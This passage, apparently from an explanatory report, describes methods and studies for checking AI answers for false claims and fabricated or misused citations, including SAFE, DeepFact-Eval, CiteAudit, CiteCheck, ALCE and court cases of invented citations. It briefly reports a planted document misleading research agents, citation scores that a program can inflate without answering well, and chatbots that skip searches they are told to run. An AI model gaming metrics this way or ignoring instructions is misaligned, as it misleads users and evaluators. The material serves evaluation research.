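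Wikipedia covers well-known people but not most of what users ask about. SAFE, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in 2024, uses Google Search instead. A language model carries out each step:

1. It splits the answer into claims.
2. It rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone.
3. It discards claims that do not help to answer the question.
4. For each remaining claim, it writes a search query, reads the short extracts that the search engine returns, and uses them to write the next query, up to five times.
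5. It reasons over everything it has found and labels the claim supported or not supported.

To check the claim about placebo, the model might first search for the drug's name plus "migraine days placebo". If the results mention only the fall of 1.8 days on the drug, the model can then search for the change in the placebo group. FActScore's software instead retrieves passages once and then requests a verdict.

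SAFE and human annotators agreed on 72% of about 16,000 claims from the FActScore biographies. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE to be right in 76. If that sample is typical, the annotators were wrong on about a fifth of all the claims (0.28 × 0.76 ≈ 0.21).

That conclusion needs some caution because the annotators had checked the claims against Wikipedia, while SAFE searched the web. If Wikipedia omitted a true claim, an annotator who followed the instructions correctly would be counted as wrong. The comparison also cannot detect mistakes that SAFE and the annotators shared. It is good evidence that software can match hired annotators on simple biographical facts at far lower cost, but it does not show how well the method works on harder material.

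### Why research claims need whole documents

A search engine usually shows only a sentence or two from a page. That is often enough to check a date of birth but seldom enough to check a claim about a clinical trial, because the relevant facts may be pages apart. For example, an extract from the trial's summary might read "reduced monthly migraine days in adults", which seems to support the claim that the drug works "in adults of all ages". But the age limit of 65 would be in the methods section, and the fall in migraine days in the placebo group might appear only in a table of results.

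*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) adds that many statements in research reports combine several papers, so no single passage can confirm them. Finding one paper that agrees with a claim is also not enough, since that paper may be outdated or disputed, or the report's writer may have picked it because it agreed. The checker has to compare the paper with the wider literature.

The DeepFact-Eval agent starts by reading the whole report that contains the claim, so it can identify which drug and trial a sentence refers to. It then writes varied search queries intended to cover the relevant literature, and a language model summarises each document the searches find. Because summaries leave things out, the agent returns to each document with specific questions, such as how old the participants were. If there is still too little evidence and the budget allows, it plans new searches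 and repeats the process. Otherwise it labels the claim supported, inconclusive or contradictory, and explains why. It judges whole sentences, and one doubtful part makes the entire sentence inconclusive.

On the researchers' own benchmark of claims from deep research reports, DeepFact-Eval's accuracy was 27.5 percentage points higher than SAFE's and 14.3 points higher than that of GPTResearcher, a general research agent that they adapted for checking. The benchmark's labels may favour DeepFact-Eval, which makes the size of its lead less certain. Experts working alone had made many mistakes on such claims, so the researchers let checking agents challenge the labels and changed a label when an auditor found the agent's evidence stronger. DeepFact-Eval belongs to the family of agents built to make those challenges, so some labels may reflect its own arguments. However, it also performed well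 on datasets that other groups had labelled. Reading so many documents is slow and expensive, so a lighter version checks related claims together.

### Checks that use no outside source

Searching is not always possible, and some methods don't need it. The most common is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree, on the theory that a model making up a detail will often make up a different one each time. When Kalai and colleagues asked an open model three times for Kalai's birthday, it gave three different dates, all wrong, so comparing the answers would have shown that it was guessing.

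Wei and colleagues asked each model every SimpleQA question 100 times. The more often a model gave its most common answer, the more likely that answer was to be correct. For o1-preview, frequency roughly matched accuracy, so an answer given in 70% of attempts was correct about 70% of the time. The models' stated confidence was a poorer guide, since it was higher than their accuracy in every case.

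But a model can also be consistently wrong. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered two or three every time, although there is only one. This is probably because models process text in chunks of several letters, which makes letters hard to count, and asking again doesn't change the chunks. A model may also repeat a false statement as reliably as a true one if the false statement appears on many web pages in its training text.

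The experiment in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* can be used to estimate how many errors remain after a model checks its answers for consistency. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they agreed and declined to answer otherwise. The percentages below are calculated from the published scores.

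| Model | Right: before → after | Wrong: before → after | Wrong among answers still given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 25% |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 37% |

For three of the models, the check removed about two-thirds of the errors, along with some correct answers. For Claude Opus 4.5, it removed only a third of the errors. Disagreement between answers is therefore a useful warning, but agreement is weak evidence that an answer is true. Because the check also removes correct answers, a developer judged on accuracy alone has a reason not to use it.

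Another option is to ask a model whether the claim is true. Min and colleagues tested this with ChatGPT as the checker. Human annotators had put InstructGPT's factual precision at 42.5%. ChatGPT's estimate was 82.1% without any reference text and 47.6% with passages from Wikipedia. Newer models have learned more facts and would probably do better, but a model that checks claims without a reference text is likely to miss falsehoods it learned in training.

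### When the knowledge source is wrong

Good outside sources can disagree. Wei and colleagues found that history.com and Wikipedia give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve. A test can drop such a question, as SimpleQA Verified does, but a checker that finds such a claim in a real answer has to decide which source to trust or report that they conflict. A single source can also contradict itself. Min and colleagues describe a Wikipedia page whose table credits a film director with one award for a debut film while its text mentions several. They also reviewed 30 claims by PerplexityAI that annotators had marked as unsupported, and found that one of those labels was due to an error in Wikipedia and three were due to mistakes by the annotators.

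Sources also go out of date. If regulators withdrew a drug they had approved in 2019, "Regulators approved the drug in 2019" would still be true, but "The drug is approved" would become false. A checker using an older copy of the regulators' records would still mark the second claim as supported. Any score should therefore include the date of the knowledge source it is based on.

Deliberate falsehoods are harder to handle, as the invented eye disease bixonimania shows. In the summer of 2024, a checker that counted sources could have found four that supported the disease's existence, all from the team that had made it up. Later, a paper in the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* cited one of the sham papers. The citation looked like independent support for the disease until the journal retracted the citing paper in March 2026. Several chatbots corrected their answers after the experiment made the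 news, so the same check could have returned opposite verdicts a few months apart.

Reading the sham papers in full would have helped. One included thanks to a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of a laboratory aboard the USS Enterprise, and listed a lead author from a university that does not exist. A two-line search extract would probably have shown neither detail. Tracing each source to its origin would also have helped, because four documents by one team count as one piece of evidence.

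Checking a research agent's claims against the files it gathered is particularly risky. In the 2026 test by Zhu and colleagues, one planted document misled the agents in more than half of their reports. A checker that used the same files would have found the false conclusion well supported. Several of the models had spotted the falsehood when they only had to check the documents and could search for other evidence, so checking is safer as a separate step with new searches.

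### Claims that nothing available can settle

Sometimes a search can't settle whether a claim is true, because the necessary study doesn't exist, as with the migraine drug in people over 65, or because the claim is too vague to test. One biography in the FActScore study said that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated money to various charities, but Kang's Wikipedia page mentioned no donations. Another said that Julia Faye had a part in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*, but neither Faye's page nor the film's mentioned the role. The annotators marked both claims as unsupported, but the missing mention is stronger evidence against the second. An encyclopedia would normally list an actor's notable films, whereas many people give to charity without anyone recording it.

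FActScore and SAFE treat contradicted claims and claims without evidence as the same failure, while DeepFact-Eval distinguishes them. In the migraine answer, the trial contradicts only the claim about placebo. The claim about all ages is unsettled. The claim about the 2023 review is strictly unsettled too, since a search can miss a review that exists, but that is unlikely here because the index should list any published review.

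An answer might make five claims, of which two are supported, one is contradicted and two are unsettled. Its factual precision is 40% (two out of five) if unsettled claims count as failures, or 67% (two out of three) if the evaluator leaves them out. Leaving them out could let a model improve its score by making claims that nobody can check. The evaluator can avoid choosing between these methods by reporting the three counts separately.

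## Does the cited reference exist?

The search for source 3, the 2023 review cited in the migraine answer, covered only one index, which is not enough to prove that the model invented the reference. A careful checker searches several places, then decides whether anything it finds is the cited work.

### Checking a reference step by step

Suppose source 3 reads "Hale and Moreno, 2023, Drugs for preventing migraine", followed by a journal's name and a DOI. A DOI, or digital object identifier, is a permanent code that a publisher registers for a paper. Checking software usually works in four steps:

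1. It splits the reference into title, authors, year, venue (the journal or conference) and identifier.
2. It looks up the identifier, then searches for the title in catalogues such as Crossref, where publishers register DOIs, and Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, which also cover papers without one. If these fail, it may search the web.
3. It compares the details of the closest record with those in the reference.
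4. It classifies the reference.

| What the search finds for source 3 | Label |
|---|---|
| The same title, authors, year, journal and DOI | Exact |
| The same title and authors, but the year is 2021 | Real, with wrong details |
| No such work anywhere, and the DOI belongs to a paper on asthma | Fabricated |
| No such work in two catalogues, and no reply from the third | Not checked |

Comparing titles requires some tolerance for typing errors. Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *CITECHECK*, score the similarity of two titles as

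100 × (1 − *d* / *L*)

where *d* is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one title into the other, and *L* is the length of the longer title. Two 50-character titles that differ by five changes score 90. Authors and years need tolerance too, because some references give only initials and a paper may appear online a year before a journal prints it.

A reference with a working identifier can still be fabricated. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) describes "chimeric" references, which combine plausible details, some from real publications, into a work that does not exist. One gave the correct identifier of a 2023 paper called "Self-Refine", but listed invented authors and added "with GPT-4" to the title. Software that stopped checking once the identifier led to a real paper would have accepted it.

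Studies also differ on which errors make a reference fabricated, so their fabrication rates measure different things. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) counts only works that do not exist and references with substantially wrong author lists. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counts a reference as fake if any essential detail is wrong, even if it is a real paper credited to the wrong conference.

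### References to web pages

Software checks a web address by requesting the page from the site. The request can fail for several reasons, and the numerical code in the site's reply helps to tell them apart.

| Reply | Likely meaning | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| The page loads | The address works, but may show a different page or an error notice | Compare the page's title with the reference |
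| A redirect | The page has moved | Check the page at the new address |
| 404, "not found" | The site deleted or moved the page, or the address never existed | Search for the title and look in a web archive |
| A request to sign in or pay | The page is probably behind a paywall | Confirm the title in a catalogue |
| 403 or 429 | The site refuses automated visitors, or has had too many requests | Open the address in an ordinary browser |

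A 404 reply is the hardest to interpret. A copy in a web archive shows that the page once existed, but the lack of a copy is weaker evidence that it never did, because archives miss many pages. If a search for the title also finds nothing, the model probably invented the address.

Links to real sources often stop working over time. İlter cites earlier research that found this in a substantial share of web references in scholarly articles, so a checker that treats every dead link as fake will overstate how often models invent references. Sites also often refuse automated requests. During İlter's study, DBLP, a catalogue of computer science papers, rejected all of them. İlter recorded failed searches as "not checked" rather than "not found".

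### CiteAudit and CiteCheck

**CiteAudit** divides the work among several agents. One extracts the details of each reference from a paper, and another looks for a close match among references the system has already verified. If there is none, a third searches the web and a fourth compares the results with the reference. The system consults Google Scholar, publishers' pages and DOI records only if the web search is inconclusive. The comparing agent must rely on the search results rather than memory, and it may not accept a mention in another paper's bibliography as proof.

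Shi and colleagues built two test sets. The generated set has 3,586 genuine references and 2,500 that they altered: 1,000 have a wrong title, 1,000 have wrong authors, and 500 have a wrong venue, year or identifier. The real-world set has 2,889 genuine references and 467 faulty ones from actual manuscripts. CiteAudit's accuracy was 96.6% on the first set and 94.9% on the second. The percentages below, calculated from the published counts, show separately how many of the faulty references it caught and how many of the genuine ones it wrongly flagged.

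| Checker | Generated set: faults caught | Generated set: false alarms | Real-world set: faults caught | Real-world set: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 97% | 4% | 95% | 5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 14% | 75% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 94% | 75% | 26% |
| GPTZero (commercial checker) | 72% | 17% | 72% | 47% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 0% | 78% | 48% |

The researchers argue that the generated references behave like real-world ones, partly because GPTZero caught 72% of the faults in both the generated and the real-world set. But GPT-5.2 flagged none of the genuine references in the generated set and almost half of those in the real-world set. A checker that does well on generated references may therefore be unusable on real-world ones.

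**CiteCheck** labels each reference as exact, minor error or major error, where a major error means that no matching work exists. It searches the catalogues in turn, and a language model scores how well the best candidate matches the reference, from 0 to 10. Scores of at least 7.25 count as exact and scores below 1.25 as major errors. If an identifier leads to a real paper with a very different title, a second model reviews the case. Without this review, accuracy fell by four points.

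Khajavi and colleagues started with 982 genuine physics references. They left 356 unchanged, had a language model introduce small errors into 300, and had it turn the other 326 into fabricated references. They used 190 references to set the thresholds and the other 792 for the test. CiteCheck's accuracy on the test was 88.9%, and the best general model, with web search and worked examples, reached 83.2%.

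CiteCheck's F1 score was 98.3 for invented references but 81.7 for small errors. The invented references may have been unusually easy to detect, because the instructions required titles with made-up names, such as "the HelioTrace Method". A chimeric reference is much closer to a real paper. The F1 scores also don't show how many genuine references CiteCheck wrongly flags.

### Why most warnings can be wrong

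Other tools produce many more false alarms than CiteAudit did in its designers' test. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five tools on 104 references, 71 of them genuine. Each tool wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the genuine references. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 faulty references but also flagged 36 genuine ones. HalluCiteChecker had the fewest false alarms, 20, but missed 15 faulty references. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education papers, a manual check confirmed only 30 of 464 suspected references as hallucinated.

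Mistakes in extracting the references, the first step, can ruin a study. In January 2026 İlter reported that 17.0% of the references in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced. The software had read the references from PDF files, where missing spaces joined DOIs to the words after them and pieces of tables looked like references. It had also extracted nothing from 16 of the papers.

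After a reader's question, İlter read the reference lists from the papers' source files instead and found that 13 of 9,012 references (0.14%) were fabricated. The first version had flagged 939 references, but none of these 13. Automatic matching alone would still have missed most of the 13, because eight had titles similar enough to real ones to count as partial matches.

When fabricated references are this rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most warnings wrong. If 4 in every 1,000 references were faulty, CiteAudit would catch nearly all 4 at the error rates measured on its real-world set, but it would also flag about 51 genuine references. Only about 7% of its warnings would then be correct. On the real-world set, 75% were correct because about one reference in seven was faulty. A person therefore needs to check each warning before accusing anyone of inventing a source.

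### An audit of 111 million references

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, used the rise in references that nobody can find to estimate how many references in a body of papers were invented, without judging individual references. They examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to August 2025. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers post papers before journals publish them, and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

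The software searched for each title in a combined copy of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and found 95.1% of them. A language model then removed references to news articles, reports and other non-academic material, and extracted the remaining titles again in case the software had misread them. This left 1.54% unmatched. The last step was a search of Google Scholar.

Google Scholar also lists works found only in other papers' reference lists, so an invented work can appear there once someone has cited it. The audit described in *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild* accepted such an entry only if it had at least three citations or its title appeared in at least three records. The audit excluded the 18.2% of references that gave no title.

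Some genuine references always go unmatched, because of human errors, faulty extraction or gaps in the catalogues. Their share was fairly stable before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the researchers used that month as a baseline and attributed the later increase to language models. The estimated number of hallucinated references in month *t* is

*N* = *R* × *ε*

where *R* is the number of references that month and *ε* is the rise in the unmatched share since November 2022. If 3 references in 1,000 went unmatched before and 7 do now, the method attributes 4 to language models but can't tell which 4. To calculate *ε*, the researchers compared references to the same journals and conferences over time, so that a shift towards citing obscure journals would not look like invention.

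By August 2025, the estimated rate was highest on SSRN, at 1.91%. It was 0.39% on arXiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 0.21% on bioRxiv. These rates imply about 12,700 hallucinated references that month. The researchers projected the trend to December to estimate a total of 146,932 for 2025.

The main assumption is that ordinary errors would have stayed at their old level. Two findings support it. Students searched by hand for 100 unmatched references from each collection, and the share that did not exist was consistent with the estimates, though samples of 100 leave a wide margin of error. The rates were also higher in fields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing. The researchers think their total is probably an underestimate. The method checks only titles, so it misses fake references that combine a real title with invented authors.

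Badalova and Mayr describe a study in *The Lancet* that gives a much lower figure for medicine, finding at least one fabricated reference in one of every 458 biomedical papers in 2025. The PubMed Central rate implies roughly one fabricated reference for every seven papers in August of that year. The *Lancet* study checked only references with a DOI or a PubMed number, which many invented references lack. We don't know how much of the gap this explains, so the true rate in biomedicine remains uncertain.

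However, both audits found a steep rise. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) also found one at computational linguistics conferences, where the number of papers with hallucinated references rose from 20 in 2024 to 275 in 2025.

Journal publication removes few hallucinated references. Zhao and colleagues tracked 2,241 bioRxiv papers that were later published in journals and estimated that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions.

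### Models that answer from memory

Published papers contain only the invented references that their authors failed to remove. Researchers find far higher rates when they ask models for references directly. In *GhostCite* (2026), 13 models invented between 14% and 95% of the references they gave. The rate rose from 28% for publications from 2000 to 99% for those from 2025.

Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, tested three models on neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and similar conditions. In March 2026, with search switched off, they asked each model for ten references on each of ten topics and told it not to invent any. Two specialists checked all 300 references without knowing which model had written each one, and agreed on 95% before discussing the rest.

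| Model | Any error | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | 8% |
| GPT-5.3 | 69% | 27% |
| Grok-4 | 73% | 50% |
| All three | 55% | 28% |

About a quarter of the references were real works with wrong details. A missing identifier was a useful warning sign, since 54% of the fabricated references had none, compared with 14% of the accurate ones. But three fabricated references had working identifiers. The study had only ten references per model on each topic, too few to show which medical topics are riskiest.

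Legal citations are harder still. *LegalCiteBench* contains about 24,000 test items based on 1,000 real opinions by US judges. In some, a model must name the right case or complete a citation without looking anything up. The best of 21 models scored below 7 out of 100 on these two tasks. On tasks of this kind, 20 of the 21 gave a specific but misleading answer more than 94% of the time. Telling models to admit uncertainty reduced some confident fabrication but did not make the citations more accurate.

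Citations to nonexistent sources regularly reach the courts. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers filed a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had made up. When the court questioned them, they supplied what they said were copies of the decisions, but ChatGPT had written those too. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, tracks these cases in a database called *AI Hallucination Cases*. *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (eDiscovery Today, 2025) reported 690 cases in mid-December 2025. By 10 October 2026, the database listed 2,184, more than three times as many, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

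The database mainly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, usually an invented case but sometimes a false quotation or argument. It misses fabrications that nobody noticed, and it may have grown partly because judges and opposing parties check more often.

### What changes when a model can search

A model with search can copy a reference's details from a page it has just found instead of reconstructing them from memory. This probably explains why research agents fabricated fewer than 1% of their citations in the *OpenBioRQ* test. The tests used different models and questions, so the gap between that figure and the 28% in neurocritical care doesn't measure the effect of search alone.

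Search also helps models that check references. In *GhostCite*, models averaged 38% accuracy when judging whether citations were valid, worse than guessing. Khajavi and colleagues gave the same models their three-label test with and without web search, using no worked examples. Search raised accuracy from 65% to 74% for GPT 5.4, from 70% to 82% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 56% to 79% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

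But a model with a search tool may not use it. Shi and colleagues found that commercial chatbots did not reliably search even when told to, and that users often could not tell where the evidence had come from. Deep research agents also still invent some of the web addresses they cite.

Search products have misled professionals too. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), a blog post, quotes a Guardian report that a senior prosecutor in England cited a non-existent case to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the case came from an AI response to an internet search. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which specialist legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, although those figures also include false statements about real law.

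### A real reference may not support the claim

An existence check compares a reference with a catalogue record. It doesn't test whether the reference supports the claim, and the software may never open the cited work. Four of the five citations in the migraine answer would pass because they point to sources 1 and 2, which are real. These include the citation for the false figure of 1.8 days.

*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who used an AI tool to revise a brief and did not check its citations. After the other side pointed out invented quotations, the lawyer filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. Looking up the cases in a catalogue would not have revealed the problem, so someone had to read the decisions and compare them with the brief.

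## Does the source say what it is cited for?

Checking a brief against the decisions it cites, as in the Delaware case, requires a standard for what counts as support. The usual one comes from Rashkin and colleagues, who call a statement *attributable to identified sources* if an ordinary reader would agree with the sentence "According to the source, X", where X is the statement. For example, a careful reader of source 1 would agree that, according to source 1, the migraine trial lasted 12 weeks, but not that the drug works in adults of all ages.

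Before checking a statement against its source, the checker fills in names and conditions from the rest of the answer so that the statement makes sense on its own. The date of the answer matters too. "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" became true only in late 2016, because the Beatles guitarist died in November 2001.

Annotators worked in two steps. They first read the answer without the source and decided whether they could understand it, because people who can see the source tend to use it to fill the gaps in an unclear sentence. They then read the source and decided whether it supported all the information in the answer. The whole answer failed if it contained a misleading phrase, left out important context or slightly changed a detail. Five people judged each example, and the majority decided.

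### Labels

This test gives a yes or a no. Many evaluations use more labels to distinguish claims the source refutes from claims it neither supports nor refutes. The table applies four common labels to the migraine answer.

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The source states the claim, or the claim follows from it | Sentence 6: the trial lasted 12 weeks |
| Partly supported | The source supports one part and leaves another open | Sentence 1: migraine days fell, but the trial included nobody over 65 |
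| Contradicted | The source shows that the claim is wrong | Sentence 2: the difference from placebo was 0.7 days, not 1.8 |
| Not mentioned | The source contains nothing about the claim | Sentence 3: source 2 has nothing on the approval |

Sentence 4 gets no label because source 3 doesn't exist, and sentence 5 has no citation to check.

Labels for citation errors can mean different things in different studies. *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models* (2026) uses two datasets. SciFact labels whether an abstract supports a claim, refutes it or gives no information about it. In NealSmith, "Unsubstantiated" means that the source contradicts the claim, although many readers would take it to mean that the source doesn't address the claim. Adding up "unsubstantiated" citations across studies without reading the definitions would therefore mix claims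 that the source contradicts with claims it doesn't address.

More labels also mean more work and more disagreement. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) had annotators choose among six categories but merged them into three for the software, on the grounds that a tool flagging citations for experts does not need to name the exact error.

### Hard cases

**Inference over several steps.** A corrected version of sentence 2, "0.7 days a month more than placebo", is not stated in source 1. It still passes because the standard allows arithmetic, and a reader can subtract 1.1 from 1.8. Other inferences need outside knowledge. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a source that lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a claim that the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader must also know that these films make up the trilogy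 and assume that all three times are for the cinema versions. Under the guidelines, annotators were not to assume anything beyond the text, but people differ in what they count as an assumption.

**Tables and figures.** A number in a table means little without its headings, units and notes. The annotators therefore saw the title and surrounding text as well as the cells when they judged descriptions of tables. Charts are harder for software. *SciClaimEval* (2026) tested 11 models that can process images on 1,664 samples from 180 papers. All had particular difficulty with claims about figures, and the best still performed well below people.

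**Sometimes two sources support a claim only when taken together.** Suppose a journal article gave only the fall of 1.8 days on the drug, and a separate appendix gave the fall of 1.1 days on placebo. A checker would need both to confirm a difference of 0.7 days, so one that compared the claim with each source separately would reject a sound citation. But if the two figures came from different trials with different patients, the difference between them would mean very little.

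**A citation after several sentences.** Suppose the answer had described the trial's length, size and age limits in three sentences and cited source 1 only after the last. A program that scores each sentence separately would count the first two as uncited, so citation recall would be one in three. If the program counted the citation as covering all three sentences, recall would be three in three. Readers often can't tell from the text which sentences the writer meant the citation to cover. *CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) offers one score that penalises every uncited statement that needs a citation and another that ignores uncited statements. Neither applies a citation to earlier sentences, so an evaluator who wants that must add a rule.

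### Checking one citation

Whether a person or a program does the work, the check usually takes five steps:

1. Match the citation to the statements it covers and to an entry in the reference list.
2. Fetch the source, in full if possible.
3. Find the passages that bear on the statement, including tables and any conditions stated elsewhere.
4. Compare the statement with those passages and choose a label.
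5. Record the words or figures that decided the label, and where they appear.

In the third step for sentence 2, the checker has to find the results for both the drug and the placebo group. The record might read "results table: 1.8 days on the drug, 1.1 on placebo", which lets a second person confirm the label in seconds. A label of "not mentioned" has no quotation to support it, so the checker should record which parts of the source they read and what they searched for.

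The second step often fails because the source is behind a paywall. When that happens, *BibAgent* (2026) uses later papers that cite the source to reconstruct what it found. But those later papers may share a mistake. Liu and colleagues describe such a case in *How Are Citations Wrong?* One study counted how many focus groups researchers had used in 220 papers, and another paper then cited it as recommending a particular number, although it had made no recommendation. The same team later examined 205 articles that cited the study and found that 50.7% had mistaken its description for advice. A checker that relied on those articles could easily have approved the error.

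Some checkers have access to the full paper but read only the abstract. *Citation Verification with AI-Powered Full-Text Analysis and Evidence-Based Reasoning* (2025) points out that such checkers miss supporting evidence, caveats about methods, discussions of limitations and contrary findings. They can therefore label a true detail as unmentioned because it appears only in the full paper, or label a claim as fully supported when it ignores an important condition.

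Truncated pages cause the same problem, as do the short search extracts that SAFE reads. Other systems read the abstract first and fetch the full paper only if the abstract isn't enough to judge the claim. That saves time, but the system may stop before it reaches a condition such as the trial's age limit. The checker should therefore record with each label how much of the source it read.

### When another source would do

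A statement whose citation fails can stay if another source supports it. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, built a program that looks for a better source among the passages the model had retrieved. It ranks them by the words they share with the claim and moves the citation only if the top passage supports the claim. Checking for support is essential because a passage that contradicts a claim may share most of its words. If no repair works, the program flags the citation for a person to review. For sentence 3, it could keep the statement about the 2019 approval and cite the regulators' records instead, provided the model had retrieved them.

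If the right source isn't among the retrieved passages, someone has to search for it. In *ATTRICITE*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) hid the citations in 299 passages from computer science papers and had models search for the paper each passage had cited. The best model, Gemma 4 31B, found it 72% of the time. This is only a rough measure of how well models can find a supporting source, because a different paper might have supported the passage equally well, and the researchers kept only passages whose source a search could find.

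### How software compares a claim with a passage

An entailment model can check a citation by estimating whether the statement follows from the cited passage. Software then turns the estimate into a yes or a no. In the simplest set-up, the model receives only the passage and the statement, without the question or the rest of the answer. If the statement uses "it" to refer to something in an earlier sentence, the model can't determine what "it" means unless someone rewrites the statement first.

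An LLM judge also receives instructions. Liu and colleagues gave each judge the citing sentence, the source passage and definitions of ten possible labels, and required it to return one label and a short reason. A judge can take the whole answer into account if the evaluator supplies it, and can apply finer labels than yes and no. However, its verdicts may change with the wording of the instructions.

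The measured share of unsupported citations can depend more on the checker than on the system being tested. Goo and colleagues ran five checkers, including an entailment model and LLM judges, on the same citations. The share marked unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%, mostly because the stricter checkers rejected sound citations.

### Citation recall and precision in ALCE

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) gives definitions of citation recall and precision that software can apply. Its benchmark, ALCE, has 3,000 questions. Models answer them from 100-word passages, which are short enough for a person to check, and cite the passages they use.

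Let φ(*p*, *s*) equal 1 if an entailment model predicts that statement *s* follows from text *p*, and 0 otherwise. Let *C* be the set of passages cited for *s*, and let *c* be a passage in *C*.

- The recall of *s* is 1 if *C* contains at least one passage and φ(*C*, *s*) = 1, with all the passages joined together. Otherwise it is 0.
- A citation *c* is irrelevant if φ(*c*, *s*) = 0 and φ(*C* without *c*, *s*) = 1. In other words, the passage doesn't support the statement alone, and the others support it without its help.
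- The precision of *c* is 1 if the recall of *s* is 1 and *c* is not irrelevant. Otherwise it is 0.

An answer's citation recall is the average score of its statements, and its citation precision is the average score of its citations. For the migraine answer, these rules give the same recall and precision as the simpler definitions given earlier.

| Sentence | Cited | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
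| 1. All ages | Source 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. 1.8 days more than placebo | Source 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Approved in 2019 | Source 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. A 2023 review agreed | Source 3 (no text exists) | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Greek origin | None | 0 | No citation to score |
| 6. Lasted 12 weeks | Source 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Whole answer** | | **1 of 6 (17%)** | **1 of 5 (20%)** |

Suppose the model had cited both source 2 and the regulators' records for the approval. Together they support sentence 3, so recall rises to two in six. Source 2 is irrelevant because it does not support the sentence on its own, while the records do. The answer now has six citations, and two of them count, so precision is also two in six, or 33%.

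When two passages each fully support a statement, ALCE counts both. It doesn't require the smallest possible set of sources, because readers may welcome a second source for an important claim such as medical advice.

The software does not recognise partial support. Source 1 supports part of sentence 1, yet it gets the same zero as source 2 gets for the approval. The rule can also penalise useful duplicates. Suppose passages A and B both give the fall on the drug, passage C gives the fall on placebo, and the statement is about the difference. B and C are sufficient without A, and A and C are sufficient without B, so A and B both count as irrelevant and score zero, even though the statement needs one of them. Gao and colleagues report that missing partial support lowers the software's precision scores relative to human ones. When they treated human judgments as correct, the software's accuracy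 was 85.1% for recall and 77.6% for precision.

A program can get high citation scores without writing a good answer. One that copied the top search result and cited it scored almost perfectly. ALCE therefore also measures fluency and correctness, and the copied text did badly on one or the other.

Optimising for the automatic score also inflates it. For one set of questions, the researchers had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall. The automatic score rose from 75.3% to 83.9%, but recall as judged by people rose only about half as much, from 74.7% to 79.3%.

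### The objection to yes-or-no scoring

Xu and colleagues argue that citations should not be judged by entailment, because it considers only the cited passage. One of their examples is a statement about inertia that cites the script of a science fiction film. The script supports the statement, so the citation gets full marks, even if the search also returned a physics textbook. Conversely, when no retrieved source supports the whole statement, a citation to the best partial source gets the lowest precision score, although it helps the reader more than no citation would.

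They also object to requiring a citation for every statement. Some statements repeat the question, draw a conclusion from earlier sentences or say that the documents contain no answer. Others come from the model's own knowledge, which none of the retrieved passages could support. Their annotators put about 13% of statements into these groups and left them out of the scoring. The stricter rule of the 2023 audit of search engines suits a reader who wants to check everything, since statements from the model's own knowledge most need checking. The looser rule is fairer to a system that can cite only what its search returned.

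The annotators first edited the citations, removing misleading, weak or redundant ones and adding better ones from the retrieved passages. They then rated the citations for each statement from 1 to 5, rather than answering yes or no. About 62% of statements got the top rating and about 10% got the lowest.

Xu and colleagues then automated the scheme with GPT-4o. Its ratings of individual statements had a correlation of 0.73 with the human ratings, compared with 0.41 for recall from an entailment model. An earlier recall measure that also used GPT-4o reached 0.61, so the gap between 0.73 and 0.41 overstates the benefit of the new scheme. The comparison also favours the new scheme because the human raters had followed its guidelines.

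When a single rating covers both support and source quality, a 2 might mean that the source contradicts the statement, or that it supports the statement but is less credible than another source. An evaluator who needs to know which should score the two separately.

### Finding an error and naming it

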